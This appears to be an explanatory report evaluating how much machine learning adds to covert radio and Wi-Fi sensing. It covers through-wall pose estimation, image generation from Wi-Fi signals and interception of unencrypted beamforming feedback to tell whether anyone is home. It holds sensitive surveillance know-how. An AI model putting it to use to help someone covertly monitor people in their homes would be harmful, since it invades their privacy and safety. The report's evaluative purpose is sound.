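# How Much AI Adds to Covert Radio Sensing and Surveillance, and How to Evaluate It

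## What can radio waves reveal about a person who carries no device?

Device-free sensing uses radio signals to infer something about a person who carries no transmitter. A router or radar sends out radio waves, the waves pass through, around and off the people nearby, and a receiver picks up the altered signal. From the changes, a computer can sometimes work out that someone is in a room, where they are, how fast they breathe or what they are doing. This is called through-wall sensing when a wall stands between the person and the equipment. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (Du, Hua and colleagues, 2023), a guide to the amendment that adds sensing to the Wi-Fi standard, traces research on Wi-Fi sensing back to the start of this century.

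Engineers often present the technique as a less intrusive alternative to cameras. *Path to Diversity*, a primer on Wi-Fi sensing (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists privacy among the technique's advantages, along with tolerance of poor light and obstructions. But a sensor that works in the dark, behind obstructions and on ordinary Wi-Fi hardware is also well suited to monitoring people without their knowledge or consent. Machine learning helps because the changes a person causes in the signal are faint and hard to separate, and a model trained on recorded examples can detect patterns that engineers never specified. What it can detect depends first on what information the signal contains.

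### Many paths, one of them moving

Indoors, a radio signal usually reaches the receiver by several routes, which engineers call multipath. Part of it travels straight there, and other parts bounce off walls, furniture and people, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability*. A human body creates new paths by reflecting some of the signal, and it absorbs or blocks some of the rest. The reflected part travels further than the direct part and so arrives later.

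Wang, Li and colleagues write the combined effect as a sum over paths. For one transmitting and one receiving antenna it is:

H(f, t) = Σ aₙ(t) · exp(−j 2π f dₙ(t) / c), summed over n = 1 to N

- H(f, t) is the channel: what the whole journey does to a wave of frequency f at time t.
- N is the number of paths, and n labels each one.
- aₙ(t) is the attenuation of path n, a complex number that covers the loss of strength and any shift on reflection.
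- dₙ(t) is the length of path n, and c is the speed of light.
- j is the square root of −1. The exponential, exp, converts path length into phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives.

Small movements change the received signal because a reflection's phase depends on its path length in wavelengths, and at 5 GHz a wavelength is only 6 cm. Suppose all the fixed paths add up to a wave of strength 1 and the reflection from a person adds a wave of strength 0.1. The total is 1.1 if the two waves arrive in step and 0.9 if they arrive exactly out of step. If the person moves 1.5 cm towards a device that both sends and receives, the round trip shortens by 3 cm, or half a wavelength, which is enough to take the total from one extreme to the other. Walking three metres towards the device takes the total through a hundred full cycles.

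When the person stands still, the total settles at, say, 1.04, and a wardrobe in the same place could produce the same number. According to Du and colleagues, the key difficulty in detecting presence is that readings taken with a motionless person generally resemble those from an empty room. Many systems make this worse by subtracting the constant part of the signal. This removes the effect of walls and furniture but, as Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, may also remove slow movement and posture. Breathing still changes the signal. If the chest rises by 5 mm, the round trip changes by 1 cm, a sixth of a wavelength at 5 GHz, which a good receiver can detect at close range.

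Some movement also can't be detected from the path length dₙ. When the transmitter and receiver are in different places, the points with equal path length form an ellipse around them, and a person who moves along that ellipse doesn't change dₙ.

### What the equipment measures

The crudest measurement is received signal strength, a single figure for how much power arrived. It is cheap to collect, and nearly every Wi-Fi device reports it. But it combines the signals from all paths into one number, and Du and colleagues note that it fluctuates with multipath and with the receiver's automatic adjustments to its amplification.

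Channel state information (CSI) is much richer. Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies, and CSI records how each was weakened and delayed between transmitter and receiver. In the formula, CSI is a set of samples of H at many values of f, repeated for every packet and every pair of antennas. Most chip makers keep CSI private, so researchers have relied on a few chip models that expose it. Measuring distance with CSI is also difficult because the transmitter and receiver run on separate clocks, and the mismatch adds random errors to the phase. Wang, Li and colleagues report median distance errors above 3 m for standard methods on such links, compared with about 1.4 m for a system in which one clock drives both ends.

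Beamforming feedback information (BFI) is a compressed summary of the channel. To aim its signal at a phone or laptop, an access point with several antennas needs the device to report how the signal is arriving. The device arranges its CSI as a matrix H, with one entry for each pair of antennas, and factorises it as H = UΣVᴴ. V holds the best directions for the access point to transmit in, Σ the strengths of the corresponding channels and U the matching directions at the receiving end. The device sends only a rounded version of V. BFI therefore lacks the amplitudes and the absolute phase, and it arrives in irregular bursts because devices send it only when traffic requires it. But it is steadier than raw CSI, since the factorising and rounding remove much of the hardware noise. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) lists systems that have used BFI to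 monitor breathing, recognise gestures and locate people. *Efficient Beamforming Feedback Information-Based Wi-Fi Sensing by Feature Selection* (2024) notes that devices send BFI to the access point in plain text, which leaves it open to interception.

A dedicated radar transmits a signal designed for measurement and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance to the target, and the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that movement causes, gives its speed towards or away from the radar. The radar's main advantage over Wi-Fi is its wider bandwidth. The pulse radars that researchers use to measure breathing occupy 1 to 2 GHz, whereas the cheap Wi-Fi hardware available when *FarSense* (2019) made the comparison used 20 or 40 MHz.

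### Bandwidth and detail

Bandwidth is the width of the band of frequencies that a signal occupies, and it sets how finely a system can separate objects by distance. A signal of bandwidth B can tell two arrivals apart only if they come at least 1/B seconds apart. At 20 MHz that is 50 nanoseconds, in which light travels 15 m. A radar echo covers the distance twice, so the range resolution, the smallest gap in distance at which two targets remain distinct, is half of that:

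Δr = c / (2B)

Range resolution is 7.5 m at a bandwidth of 20 MHz, longer than most living rooms, 0.94 m at 160 MHz and 15 cm at 1 GHz. The three radars in *American Sign Language Recognition Using RF Sensing* (2020) had resolutions of about 5, 10 and 20 cm, enough to begin separating a hand from a torso. Wang, Li and colleagues show that two people 1.2 m apart merge into one blob at 20 MHz and separate at 320 MHz, but merge again when they are 0.8 m apart. The limit depends on the total spread of frequencies measured, not on the width of any single channel. The same primer describes a system that sampled slices of spectrum across 4.7 GHz and used a neural network to reconstruct the picture, separating three people standing within 0.4 m.

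Resolution, the smallest separation at which a receiver can tell two targets apart, is different from accuracy in locating one target. A lone target produces a single peak, and a receiver can find the middle of a broad peak precisely if there is little noise. *Extracting Range-Doppler Information of Moving Targets from Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (Sanson, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the error as roughly Δr divided by √(2 × SNR), where Δr is the resolution and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With an SNR of 100, a resolution of 0.94 m still allows an error of about 7 cm. In the paper's test, an ordinary laptop's Wi-Fi card tracked a moving metal plate to within centimetres. A report that Wi-Fi located one person to within a few centimetres can therefore be sound without showing that Wi-Fi could tell apart two people on the same sofa.

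How finely a system can measure speed depends on its carrier frequency and how long it observes, not on its bandwidth. In the same study, the Wi-Fi card could distinguish speeds 0.03 m/s apart and the comparison radar only 0.07 m/s, although the radar had 25 times the bandwidth. This is largely why Wi-Fi sensing developed as motion sensing. *Using Wi-Fi Signal as Sensing Medium* (2022) calls the range resolution of early Wi-Fi "almost useless" indoors and explains that Doppler became the main measure instead.

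### What a wall does

Radio engineers measure signal loss in decibels (dB). A 10 dB loss cuts power to a tenth, and a 3 dB loss cuts it to about half. *See Through Walls with Wi-Fi!* (Adib and Katabi, 2013) lists typical losses at 2.4 GHz for one pass through a wall: 9 dB for a hollow interior wall, 18 dB for 18 inches of concrete and 40 dB for reinforced concrete. A signal sent from outside the room must cross the wall twice to return, which doubles the loss in decibels. The hollow wall then leaves about one part in 60 of the power, and the 18-inch concrete wall about one in 4,000, before accounting for how little a body reflects. The wall also reflects some of the signal straight back, which can overload the receiver.

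Adib and Katabi built a device that used a 20 MHz channel and cancelled the reflections from everything stationary, including the wall. When pointed at a closed room with hollow walls, it correctly counted zero, one, two and three moving people 100%, 100%, 85% and 90% of the time. Those figures are rough because they come from 80 trials with eight volunteers. The device detected people through 8 inches of concrete but not through thicker concrete. Because it cancelled reflections from anything still, it could find only people who moved.

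Higher frequencies usually fare worse. Shakya, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Wideband Penetration Loss through Building Materials and Partitions*, measured ten materials at two frequencies and found a greater loss at the higher one every time. Seven of the ten, with transmitting and receiving antennas aligned, gave these one-way losses:

| Material | Loss at 6.75 GHz | Loss at 16.95 GHz |
|---|---|---|
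| Drywall panel | 0.6 dB | 1.2 dB |
| Plasterboard wall | 2.1 dB | 4.5 dB |
| Clear glass | 3.6 dB | 3.7 dB |
| Wooden door | 5.8 dB | 6.1 dB |
| Cinder-block wall | 13.4 dB | 15.0 dB |
| Heat-reflecting glass wall | 33.7 dB | 42.3 dB |
| Steel door | 43.2 dB | 58.5 dB |

*Effects of building materials and structures on radio-wave propagation* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, gives the loss per metre in poorly conducting materials as proportional to σ/√ε′, where σ is the conductivity and ε′ the relative permittivity, a measure of how the material responds to an electric field. Because σ usually rises with frequency while ε′ in most cases shows no trend, the loss usually rises too. There are exceptions. In *Experimental Analysis and Modeling of Penetration Loss for Building Materials* (2024), the loss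 through concrete rose slowly with frequency, from about 13 to 27 dB, but the loss through glass fell, rose and fell again. A likely cause is reflections inside a pane or between layers, which strengthen or cancel one another depending on the wavelength.

How much of a signal passes through a wall or window often depends more on the material than on the frequency. Heat-reflecting glass blocked far more of the signal than a cinder-block wall did, so "through a wall" in a paper's title means little unless the paper specifies the material. Choosing a frequency still involves a trade-off, because the widest channels, which give the finest range resolution, are mostly at high frequencies that walls block well.

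### From presence to image

The things people try to learn from these signals run from easy to very hard, in roughly this order:

| Task | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone there? | A motionless person resembles an empty room |
| Counting | How many people? | Reflections from neighbouring bodies merge |
| Location | Where is the person? | Clock errors and narrow bandwidth blur distance |
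| Breathing | How fast does the person breathe? | The chest moves by millimetres |
| Activity | What is the person doing? | One action gives different signals in different places |
| Body pose | Where are the head and limbs? | Many weak reflections come from a single body |
| Identity | Which person is it? | Room, clothing and position also alter the signal |
| Image | What shape are the body and the room? | Needs fine detail in distance and angle together |

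The order is only approximate. Measuring the breathing of one person beside the receiver is easier than locating someone behind concrete, and measuring the breathing of several people at once is harder than either. Identification covers two problems. Most experiments test closed-set identification, in which the system must choose from a fixed list of known people and cannot answer "none of them". Recognising that someone is not on the list is a further step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that two people doing the same thing in the same spot can produce quite different signals, which makes activities harder to recognise but provides a basis for telling individuals apart.

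Du and colleagues report the targets that the group behind the Wi-Fi sensing amendment set for some of these tasks. The target for detecting presence among several people is a range resolution of 0.5 to 2 m, which a 160 MHz channel can meet. Locating a person has a target accuracy of 0.2 m, and reconstructing a room or a skeleton in three dimensions has targets of 0.01 m in distance and 2 degrees in angle. The group assigned the last two tasks to Wi-Fi's 60 GHz band, where walls are a serious obstacle. These are engineering targets for dependable products, not physical limits. Du and colleagues also cite experiments that recovered skeletons at 5.4 to 7 GHz, and others that did so from channel state information (CSI) using machine learning.

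### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. The baseline is the tools, knowledge and products already available to that person. The success rate with AI is not enough to determine uplift, because uplift also depends on what people can do at baseline. Suppose people using an AI system correctly count the occupants of a closed room in nine trials out of ten. If the same people manage eight out of ten with existing software, the uplift is one trial in ten. If they could not do it at all without the AI system, the uplift is nine in ten.

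Conventional methods already do some radio sensing tasks well. By 2013 Adib and Katabi could count a few moving people through an interior wall, and the military had through-wall radars with 2 GHz of bandwidth and antenna arrays 2.4 m long. An AI system that detects movement behind plasterboard has therefore added little to what was possible, though it may have made detection cheaper or possible for people without the training. A model that interprets the readings should be compared with conventional signal processing applied to the same recordings. An assistant that helps someone assemble a system should be compared with what the same person could do using a search engine, published papers and whatever is on sale. A police force that can buy a through-wall radar may gain almost nothing from such an assistant, while a stalker with a laptop may gain a good deal.

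## What has machine learning added to radio sensing?

By 2014 engineers could follow a moving person through a wall with typical errors of 10 to 20 cm in each direction, using radar and conventional signal processing. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on recorded examples, has since added the positions of limbs, the outline of a body and rough pictures of a room. It has also recovered some of this detail from ordinary Wi-Fi hardware, though mostly in rooms where the network's training examples were recorded. There is much less evidence that it has made sensing easier for people without technical training, or workable in many more places.

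### Tracking with hand-written rules

Wi-Vi, the 2013 device that counted people behind hollow walls, could also estimate the direction of a moving person. Radars usually do this with a row of antennas, by comparing how the echo arrives at each one. Adib and Katabi used a single receiving antenna and took successive readings as the person moved, which gives much the same information. The person had to move about 50 cm for a sharp result. Wi-Vi could also recognise simple gestures by someone in a closed room. It decoded every gesture message sent from within 5 m, three quarters from 8 m and none from beyond 9 m.

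Adib, Kabelac and colleagues (2014), in *3D Tracking via Body Radio Reflections*, went further with WiTrack, a radar that located a person in three dimensions. The frequency of its signal rises steadily, so by the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. The gap between the two frequencies gives the distance the echo has travelled:

distance = c × Δf / slope

Here c is the speed of light, Δf is the frequency gap and slope is the rate at which the frequency rises. WiTrack swept across 1.69 GHz, which gives a range resolution of 8.8 cm. It calculated the person's position from the distances measured at three receiving antennas.

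Much of the difficulty was in discarding unwanted echoes, and the engineers wrote rules to do this. Walls and furniture stay at the same distance, so WiTrack removed their echoes by subtracting each sweep from the one before. An echo that bounces off a person and then off a side wall travels further than the direct echo, so WiTrack kept the nearest strong one. It also discarded jumps in measured distance that were too abrupt for a human body.

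In the through-wall test, WiTrack's radar stood outside a room while a person moved inside. The median error was 10 to 13 cm in each horizontal direction and 21 cm in height. In a separate test of 133 trials with 11 people, WiTrack distinguished falls from standing, walking and sitting with 96.9% accuracy. It could track only one moving person at a time.

Limbs are harder to handle with rules like these. At a wavelength of about 5 cm, the body reflects radio waves like a mirror, so an arm or leg returns a signal to the radar only at certain angles. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* that a single reading therefore captures some body parts and misses others. An earlier system, RF-Capture, dealt with this by combining parts detected at different moments into one coarse, static figure.

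### Learning from a camera

Zhao and colleagues used a neural network instead, in a system called RF-Pose. A network needs training examples with correct answers, and people can't look at a plot of radio reflections and mark where the elbow is. The researchers therefore attached a webcam to the radar and recorded from both at once. OpenPose, existing software that finds people's joints in photographs, located 14 points on each body in the video. The radio network then learned to predict those points from the radar readings alone:

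minimise Σ L(T(I), S(R)) over all recorded pairs (I, R)

L(T, S) = −Σ [T log S + (1 − T) log(1 − S)], summed over all pixels and joints

- I is a camera image and R is the radar data from the same moment.
- T(I) is the output of the camera software, called the teacher: for each joint, a map of how likely the joint is to be at each pixel.
- S(R) is the same kind of map from the radio network, called the student.
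- L is the penalty for disagreement between the two.

RF-Pose uses a camera during training but needs only the radar afterward. *KOALA* (2026), a paper on predicting a person's next movements from Wi-Fi, describes training with a camera as the dominant approach in early work on Wi-Fi pose estimation.

The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity by hundreds of people in 50 places around their campus. They tested the system in places they had left out of training and on people behind a wall, where eight extra cameras recorded the correct poses for comparison. None of the training data came from behind a wall. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a system detects everyone present, reports no one who isn't there and places the joints close to the hand-labelled positions.

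| Test | Average precision | With a loose match | With a strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Pose, people in view | 62.4 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| OpenPose, people in view | 68.8 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
| RF-Pose, people behind a wall | 58.1 | 85.0 | 66.1 |

When approximate positions counted as correct, RF-Pose outperformed OpenPose, which supplied its training labels, partly because OpenPose sometimes found people in posters and reflections. OpenPose was better at exact positions. RF-Pose was better with large body parts than small ones, scoring 75.5 for heads and 51.9 for wrists. Its accuracy fell only slightly when people were behind a wall because, according to Zhao and colleagues, a wall weakens the signal but keeps its structure. The through-wall test was somewhat easier in one respect because it had at most three people at a time, compared with up to 14 in the recordings made in view.

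The researchers also used the skeletons to identify people. They trained a second network on eight minutes of walking by each of 100 people, and it named the walker from a two-second clip 83.4% of the time in the open and 84.4% through a wall. This was closed-set identification, meaning the network chose only among those 100 people, and they did nothing but walk. The network also needed labelled recordings of each person in advance, which someone spying on strangers would not normally have.

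### From radar to Wi-Fi antennas

RF-Pose depended on a specialised radar with 1.78 GHz of bandwidth and a carefully synchronised array of 20 antennas. *Person-in-WiFi* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used a camera to train a model on readings from six ordinary Wi-Fi antennas, three sending and three receiving. Its 20 MHz channel was far too narrow to separate a head from a foot by distance. For each video frame, the system had 1,350 readings, from nine antenna pairs at 30 frequencies and five moments. Because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 unknown values, many different images could fit the same readings.

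Eight volunteers took part in groups of up to five, but nearly two thirds of the frames contained only one person. The recordings covered 16 arrangements of antennas and furniture in an office and a classroom. In the main test, the network was trained on the first 80% of each group's recording and tested on the last 20%, so the same people and rooms appeared in both training and testing.

One task was to draw each person's outline. The network usually found the body but rarely drew its edges accurately. Overlap was measured as the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines divided by the area they cover together. It reached at least 50% in 91% of test frames, at least 75% in 20%, and at least 90% in none.

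The other task was to locate joints. On 160 frames the researchers labelled by hand, the Wi-Fi system placed 79% of joints correctly, compared with 89% for OpenPose. A joint counted as correct if the error was within a fifth of the diagonal of a box drawn around the person, or more than 30 cm for a standing adult. When the researchers held two of the 16 arrangements out of training, the score fell to 19%. Extra training that pushed the network to ignore differences between rooms raised it to 31%.

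*DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023) used the same recordings for a more ambitious task, mapping the surface of the body. Its network assigned each pixel of a body to one of 24 regions and estimated the pixel's position on that region's surface. Its average precision was about half that of a camera model: 43.5 against 84.7 for finding people, and 45.3 against 81.8 for mapping the body surface. The paper describes its performance as comparable to that of image-based methods.

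The reference labels for those scores came from a camera-based model closely related to the one in the comparison, which favours the camera. The researchers also chose test frames at random, so most were nearly identical to a frame in the training data, which favours both systems. In an arrangement left out of training, the Wi-Fi scores fell to 27.3 and 25.4 and the camera's to about 60. The Wi-Fi model also made mistakes with rare poses and with three or more people.

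Neither study put a wall between the people and the antennas. The camera that supplied the labels stood with the receiver and needed a clear view of the people, so both results concern sensing within a room. RF-Pose's through-wall result came from very different equipment, so it isn't evidence that either system works through walls.

### Pose estimation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly predicts joints in three dimensions and reports the average distance between each predicted joint and its true position:

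error = (1/J) Σ ‖p̂ⱼ − pⱼ‖

*RePos* (Hou and Ohtsuki, 2026) compared Wi-Fi methods for estimating the positions of a person's joints, using a dataset recorded in a single environment with one person at a time. The average distance between the predicted and true joint positions fell from 132 mm for a method published in 2023 to 87 mm for the paper's own method.

They also trained on three rooms of MM-Fi, a public dataset of 40 people in four rooms, and tested in the fourth. Their best method had errors of 254 to 296 mm, depending on the activities, which was 10 to 21% lower than with earlier methods. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026), which first trains on unlabeled Wi-Fi recordings, reports errors of 248 mm in an unseen office, 296 mm in a corridor and 428 mm in a classroom.

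Much of the error concerns where the person is, rather than how the body is arranged. To measure the two separately, researchers shift, turn and resize the predicted skeleton until it fits the true one as well as possible, and then measure what is left:

aligned error = (1/J) Σ ‖s R p̂ⱼ + v − pⱼ‖

Here s is the change in size, R is the rotation and v is the shift. In the unseen MM-Fi room, every method that Hou and Ohtsuki tested had an aligned error of 99 to 122 mm. Their improvement came mainly from placing the body more accurately, but the pelvis position was still off by 203 to 261 mm.

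Yin, Brambilla and Nicoli (2026), in *Human Walking Sensing and Pose Estimation in the 6 GHz Band*, found a similar split. They tested four existing networks on recordings of a person walking in a 3 m by 3 m area surrounded by three software-controlled radios. The best error after alignment was 6.4 cm, but the predicted skeletons were around 50 cm from the actual person. Alignment removes errors in position and orientation, so a skeleton in the wrong place and facing the wrong way can still score perfectly. The 6.4 cm figure is also probably slightly too low, because they chose the best version of each network using the same two walks that they used to score it.

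### Pictures from Wi-Fi

Producing an image from radio doesn't require machine learning. *Through-the-Wall Imaging Exploiting 2.4GHz Commodity Wi-Fi* (2019) reports three-dimensional images of a scene behind a 6 cm wooden wall. The method, a form of holography, takes readings from a pair of antennas at many positions and calculates where the reflections came from, without using photographs of rooms or people.

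Generative methods draw on such photographs. An early system produced colour images of 64 by 64 pixels that put people in the right place but did poorly when they moved, according to Ramesh and Nishio (2025), in *High-resolution efficient image generation from WiFi CSI*. Their own system, LatentCSI, uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on a very large collection of pictures. Stable Diffusion has an encoder that compresses a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into 16,384 numbers, and a decoder that turns those numbers back into a picture. Ramesh and Nishio trained a small network to predict the compressed version from Wi-Fi:

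minimise the average of ‖f(x) − μ(y)‖²

Here x is the strength of the Wi-Fi signal at each frequency, y is the photograph taken at the same moment, μ(y) is the compressed photograph and f is the network. The trained network processes a new Wi-Fi reading, and the decoder turns its output into a picture. Stable Diffusion can also alter the picture to follow a written description.

For the main test, one person walked back and forth in a small room for 25 minutes while a camera and a Wi-Fi link recorded 15,000 matched pairs. The network was tested on a tenth of those pairs, so it had already seen the same person in the same room during training. A second test used part of the MM-Fi dataset, with two people making four arm movements in one room. Both tests compared the network with one of similar design that predicted the pixels directly.

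| Test | Method | Realism score (lower is better) | Pixel error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person walking | LatentCSI | 134 | 19.0 |
| One person walking | Direct prediction | 268 | 20.5 |
| Arm movements | LatentCSI | 28 | 7.9 |
| Arm movements | Direct prediction | 48 | 7.2 |

The realism score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, so pictures can score well by looking realistic even if they show the wrong thing. In the arm-movement test, LatentCSI scored much better on realism and slightly worse on pixel error, so the pretrained generator had made the pictures more convincing but not more accurate.

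### How much comes from the measurement

A network that reconstructs a scene combines two kinds of information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, separates them:

P(scene | signal) ∝ P(signal | scene) × P(scene)

P(signal | scene) is how well a possible scene accounts for the signal, and P(scene) is how likely that scene was before the measurement. A network learns its estimate of P(scene) from its training data. If many scenes would produce nearly the same signal, P(scene) largely determines the answer.

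A network trained to minimise squared error does best by giving the average of all the training answers that fit the signal. When the signal contains little information about position, for example, the network's estimate drifts towards the middle of the positions in its training data.

Hou and Ohtsuki conclude that the part of their system that locates people mainly reproduces the training positions. The average true position of people's bodies differed by 278 mm between the three training rooms and the unseen room, but the average predicted position differed by 13 mm. The network kept placing people near where they had stood in the training rooms, and its error of 261 mm was about the size of the shift it missed.

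Their estimates of body posture held up better, but it is hard to say how much the radio signal contributed. People standing in a room have broadly similar skeletons, so a system that ignored the signal and always drew the average skeleton would get many joints roughly right. It would be useful to report that system's accuracy alongside the network's. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, like Geng and colleagues, saw errors with rare poses, which also suggests that the networks are biased towards common ones.

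Even more of a generated image comes from what the network learned in training. In the walking test, LatentCSI turned 1,992 signal readings into a colour picture with 786,432 values. The furniture and walls appeared in every training photograph, so the network could draw them without any radio signal. Ramesh and Nishio say that in the arm-movement test, where the background hardly changed, direct prediction scored well partly by memorising the background.

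LatentCSI produced different pictures from the same Wi-Fi reading when given different written descriptions, so the differences can't have come from the radio. Ramesh and Nishio acknowledge that compression removes faces, fine textures and lettering, and that a description can fill them in. They present this loss of detail as a privacy protection, since earlier methods trained directly on photographs could reproduce faces from the training set. It also makes a convincing face in such a picture worthless as evidence of who was in the room. The Wi-Fi reading did supply roughly where the person was and which way they faced, or how they held their arms.

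RF-Pose is the best evidence that a network can rely mainly on the measured signal. It located people in places that were not in its training data, and behind walls even though no training example included a wall. Memorised positions would have failed in both cases. Its radar had a depth resolution of about 10 cm and could separate directions 15 degrees apart, so the network had far less to infer.

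### Four kinds of gain

Machine learning could let someone who watches people by radio infer finer detail, use cheaper hardware, work with less expertise, or cover more places and people.

The evidence is strongest that machine learning lets radio sensors infer finer detail. RF-Capture used conventional processing to combine readings over time into one coarse figure, while RF-Pose used a neural network to produce moving skeletons of several people at once. Their radars had the same kind of antenna array and about the same bandwidth, so better equipment doesn't explain the gain. Nobody can measure the gain exactly, because the two systems were never tested on the same recordings. WiTrack is a weaker comparison because it had only four antennas.

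The evidence for cheaper hardware is mixed. Geng and colleagues put the price of two household routers at about $60, compared with $200 to $600 for an ordinary radar detector. But $60 is the price of routers with the right number of antennas, and those routers may not expose the channel state information (CSI) that the method needs. Conventional methods had also made hardware simpler already. Wi-Vi did without the wide bandwidth and long antenna array of military radars, and it used no deep learning. What learning added was body pose on similarly modest equipment, under easier conditions:

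| System | Bandwidth | Output | Most people at once | Wall in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Vi, Adib and Katabi | 20 MHz | Number and direction of people | 3 | Yes |
| WiTrack, Adib and colleagues | 1.69 GHz | Position | 1 | Yes |
| RF-Pose, Zhao and colleagues | 1.78 GHz | 14 joints | 14 in view, 3 behind a wall | Yes |
| Person-in-WiFi, Wang, Zhou and colleagues | 20 MHz | Outline and 25 joints | 5 | No |
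| RePos, Hou and Ohtsuki | 40 MHz in MM-Fi | 17 joints | 1 | No |
| Four networks, Yin and colleagues | 16 MHz on each of three channels | 13 joints | 1 | No |

Of these systems, only those with more than 1.5 GHz of bandwidth located a body or its joints to within centimetres through a wall. Choosing between radar and Wi-Fi still involved a trade-off in November 2026, when *RadPose* (2026) described radar as needing dedicated hardware and Wi-Fi sensing as often working poorly in unfamiliar places.

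None of these studies measured whether learning reduces the expertise required. A network spares its user from writing rules for every kind of reflection, but somebody still has to record radio and video together, match them in time and train the model. Some of that work is now easier to reuse because the MM-Fi dataset is public and *HPE-Li* (Gian, Lai and colleagues, 2024) comes with code for a pose network designed to need little computing power. To show that less expertise is needed, researchers would have to compare beginners who have these resources with beginners who have only conventional tools. Coding agents might also help beginners, but that benefit would be separate from any provided by the sensing network.

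Of the four, wider coverage is the weakest for Wi-Fi. Routers are already in most buildings, so a single model that worked everywhere would greatly extend what someone could monitor. Current models lose much of their accuracy in an unfamiliar room, though pretraining on many datasets may narrow the gap. Hou and Ohtsuki point out that the alternative, collecting new data in each space, takes more effort with every space added. It is also poorly suited to covert use, because the usual way of collecting labels requires a camera in the room. RF-Pose avoided this problem with its specialised radar, at least around one campus and at distances of up to 40 feet (12 m).

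### Limits that training cannot remove

A basic result in information theory limits what any processing can achieve. If X is the scene, Y is the signal that reaches the receiver and f(Y) is whatever a computer makes of that signal, then:

I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

In the formula, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No network, however large, can therefore extract more information about a scene than the signal contains. Training can add knowledge of what rooms and bodies are usually like, but information about what is happening in a particular room now has to come from the signal.

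More training examples can't recover signal power lost to an obstacle, and metal is the clearest case. RF-Pose failed when a metal cabinet hid a person, because the cabinet blocked the signal. Reinforced concrete is nearly as bad, since at most one part in 100 million of a 2.4 GHz signal's power remains after the round trip. More transmitted power or a more sensitive receiver can make up for some of that loss.

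People also block one another because the body is opaque at the frequencies that pass through walls, so someone standing directly behind another person may return almost no signal. When people stand close together, their reflections merge, and RF-Pose lost track of some of them. The problem is worse for Wi-Fi because of its narrower bandwidth, and *WiFi-JEPA* describes overlapping signals from several people as a known weakness of the whole approach. A network can interpret a merged reflection as two people of ordinary shape, but it cannot distinguish between two arrangements of those people that produce the same signal.

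Measuring for longer improves accuracy. RF-Pose's average precision was 30.8 when Zhao and colleagues gave it 6 radar frames at a time (a fifth of a second) and 62.4 when they gave it 100 (a little over three seconds). As people moved, limbs that had been reflecting the signal away turned towards the radar, and the network could combine what it received at different moments, though it has far less to combine when someone keeps still.

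## What can a hidden listener learn from ordinary Wi-Fi traffic?

Person-in-WiFi and similar systems rely on antennas that researchers set up around the people they want to sense. Someone spying on a home or a café usually can't do that, but can pick up the Wi-Fi transmissions that leave the building. In 2025, two research teams published tests of what such a listener could learn from beamforming feedback information (BFI), the unencrypted channel summaries that phones and laptops send to an access point. One team's attack, LeakyBeam, detects whether anyone is at home without using a trained neural network. The other team's attack, BFId, depends on one to recognise people by their walk, and its 99.5% accuracy comes from an easier test than most press coverage suggests.

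### Why a wall matters less

A listener outside a house who measures channel state information (CSI) receives a signal that the wall has weakened and that movement in the street also affects. With beamforming feedback information (BFI), a device inside the house takes the measurement and sends the result as a digital message. The wall weakens this transmission too, but a listener who can decode it gets the same numbers as the access point.

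In *Lend Me Your Beam*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same laptop outside a home. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on occupied and empty homes. Guessing would score 50%. The CSI method scored 68.3% right outside the wall and about 50.6% at 5 m, while LeakyBeam still scored about 88.3% at 20 m.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the CSI method, which detected only movement. If half the occupants are sitting or standing still, as in the paper's main test, a detector that catches every moving person and nobody else scores only 75%. But that doesn't explain why the CSI method fell to chance within 5 m. When people walked about near the listener, its rate of recognising an empty home also fell from 95.9% to 50.2%, while LeakyBeam's fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

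BFI is also available from many more devices than CSI. *Enabling Ubiquitous Wi-Fi Sensing with Beamforming Reports* (2023), which includes a city-scale survey of Wi-Fi devices in use, describes the availability of CSI as extremely limited. Citing that survey, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) report in *BFId* that fewer than 6% of devices allowed CSI extraction, while more than half supported BFI. Xiao and colleagues cite the same work for a BFI share of over 73% among devices that meet the Wi-Fi 5 standard or a later one. The narrower group may explain the higher figure. The share of homes exposed is probably higher than the share of devices, because one suitable device is enough to expose a home.

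### Detecting whether anyone is home

Xiao and colleagues tested eight models of access point in three places, putting the device that sends the feedback in three different positions in each place. This gave nine layouts but only three sets of walls. Eight volunteers acted as occupants. For every combination of access point and layout, the researchers made 54 recordings of 30 seconds each, split equally between nobody present, someone moving and someone keeping still. These 3,888 recordings lasted about 32 hours. Further experiments brought the total to more than 49 hours and about 1.6 million feedback messages.

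LeakyBeam looks for movement first and then for breathing. Adding the breathing test found many more people at the cost of a few more false alarms:

| What LeakyBeam looked for | Occupied homes it called occupied | Empty homes it called empty |
|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 57.9% | 99.7% |
| Movement and breathing | 82.7% | 96.7% |

People who keep still account for most of the remaining misses. If LeakyBeam detected every moving person, the overall figure implies that it detected only about 65% of the still ones. Detection also depends on distance from the Wi-Fi device inside the home. In a separate test, LeakyBeam could detect someone walking up to 7 m from the device, and it detected someone sitting 4 m away 86.7% of the time. The still volunteers stood or sat, and none slept, so the results provide little evidence of how well LeakyBeam would detect people at home at night.

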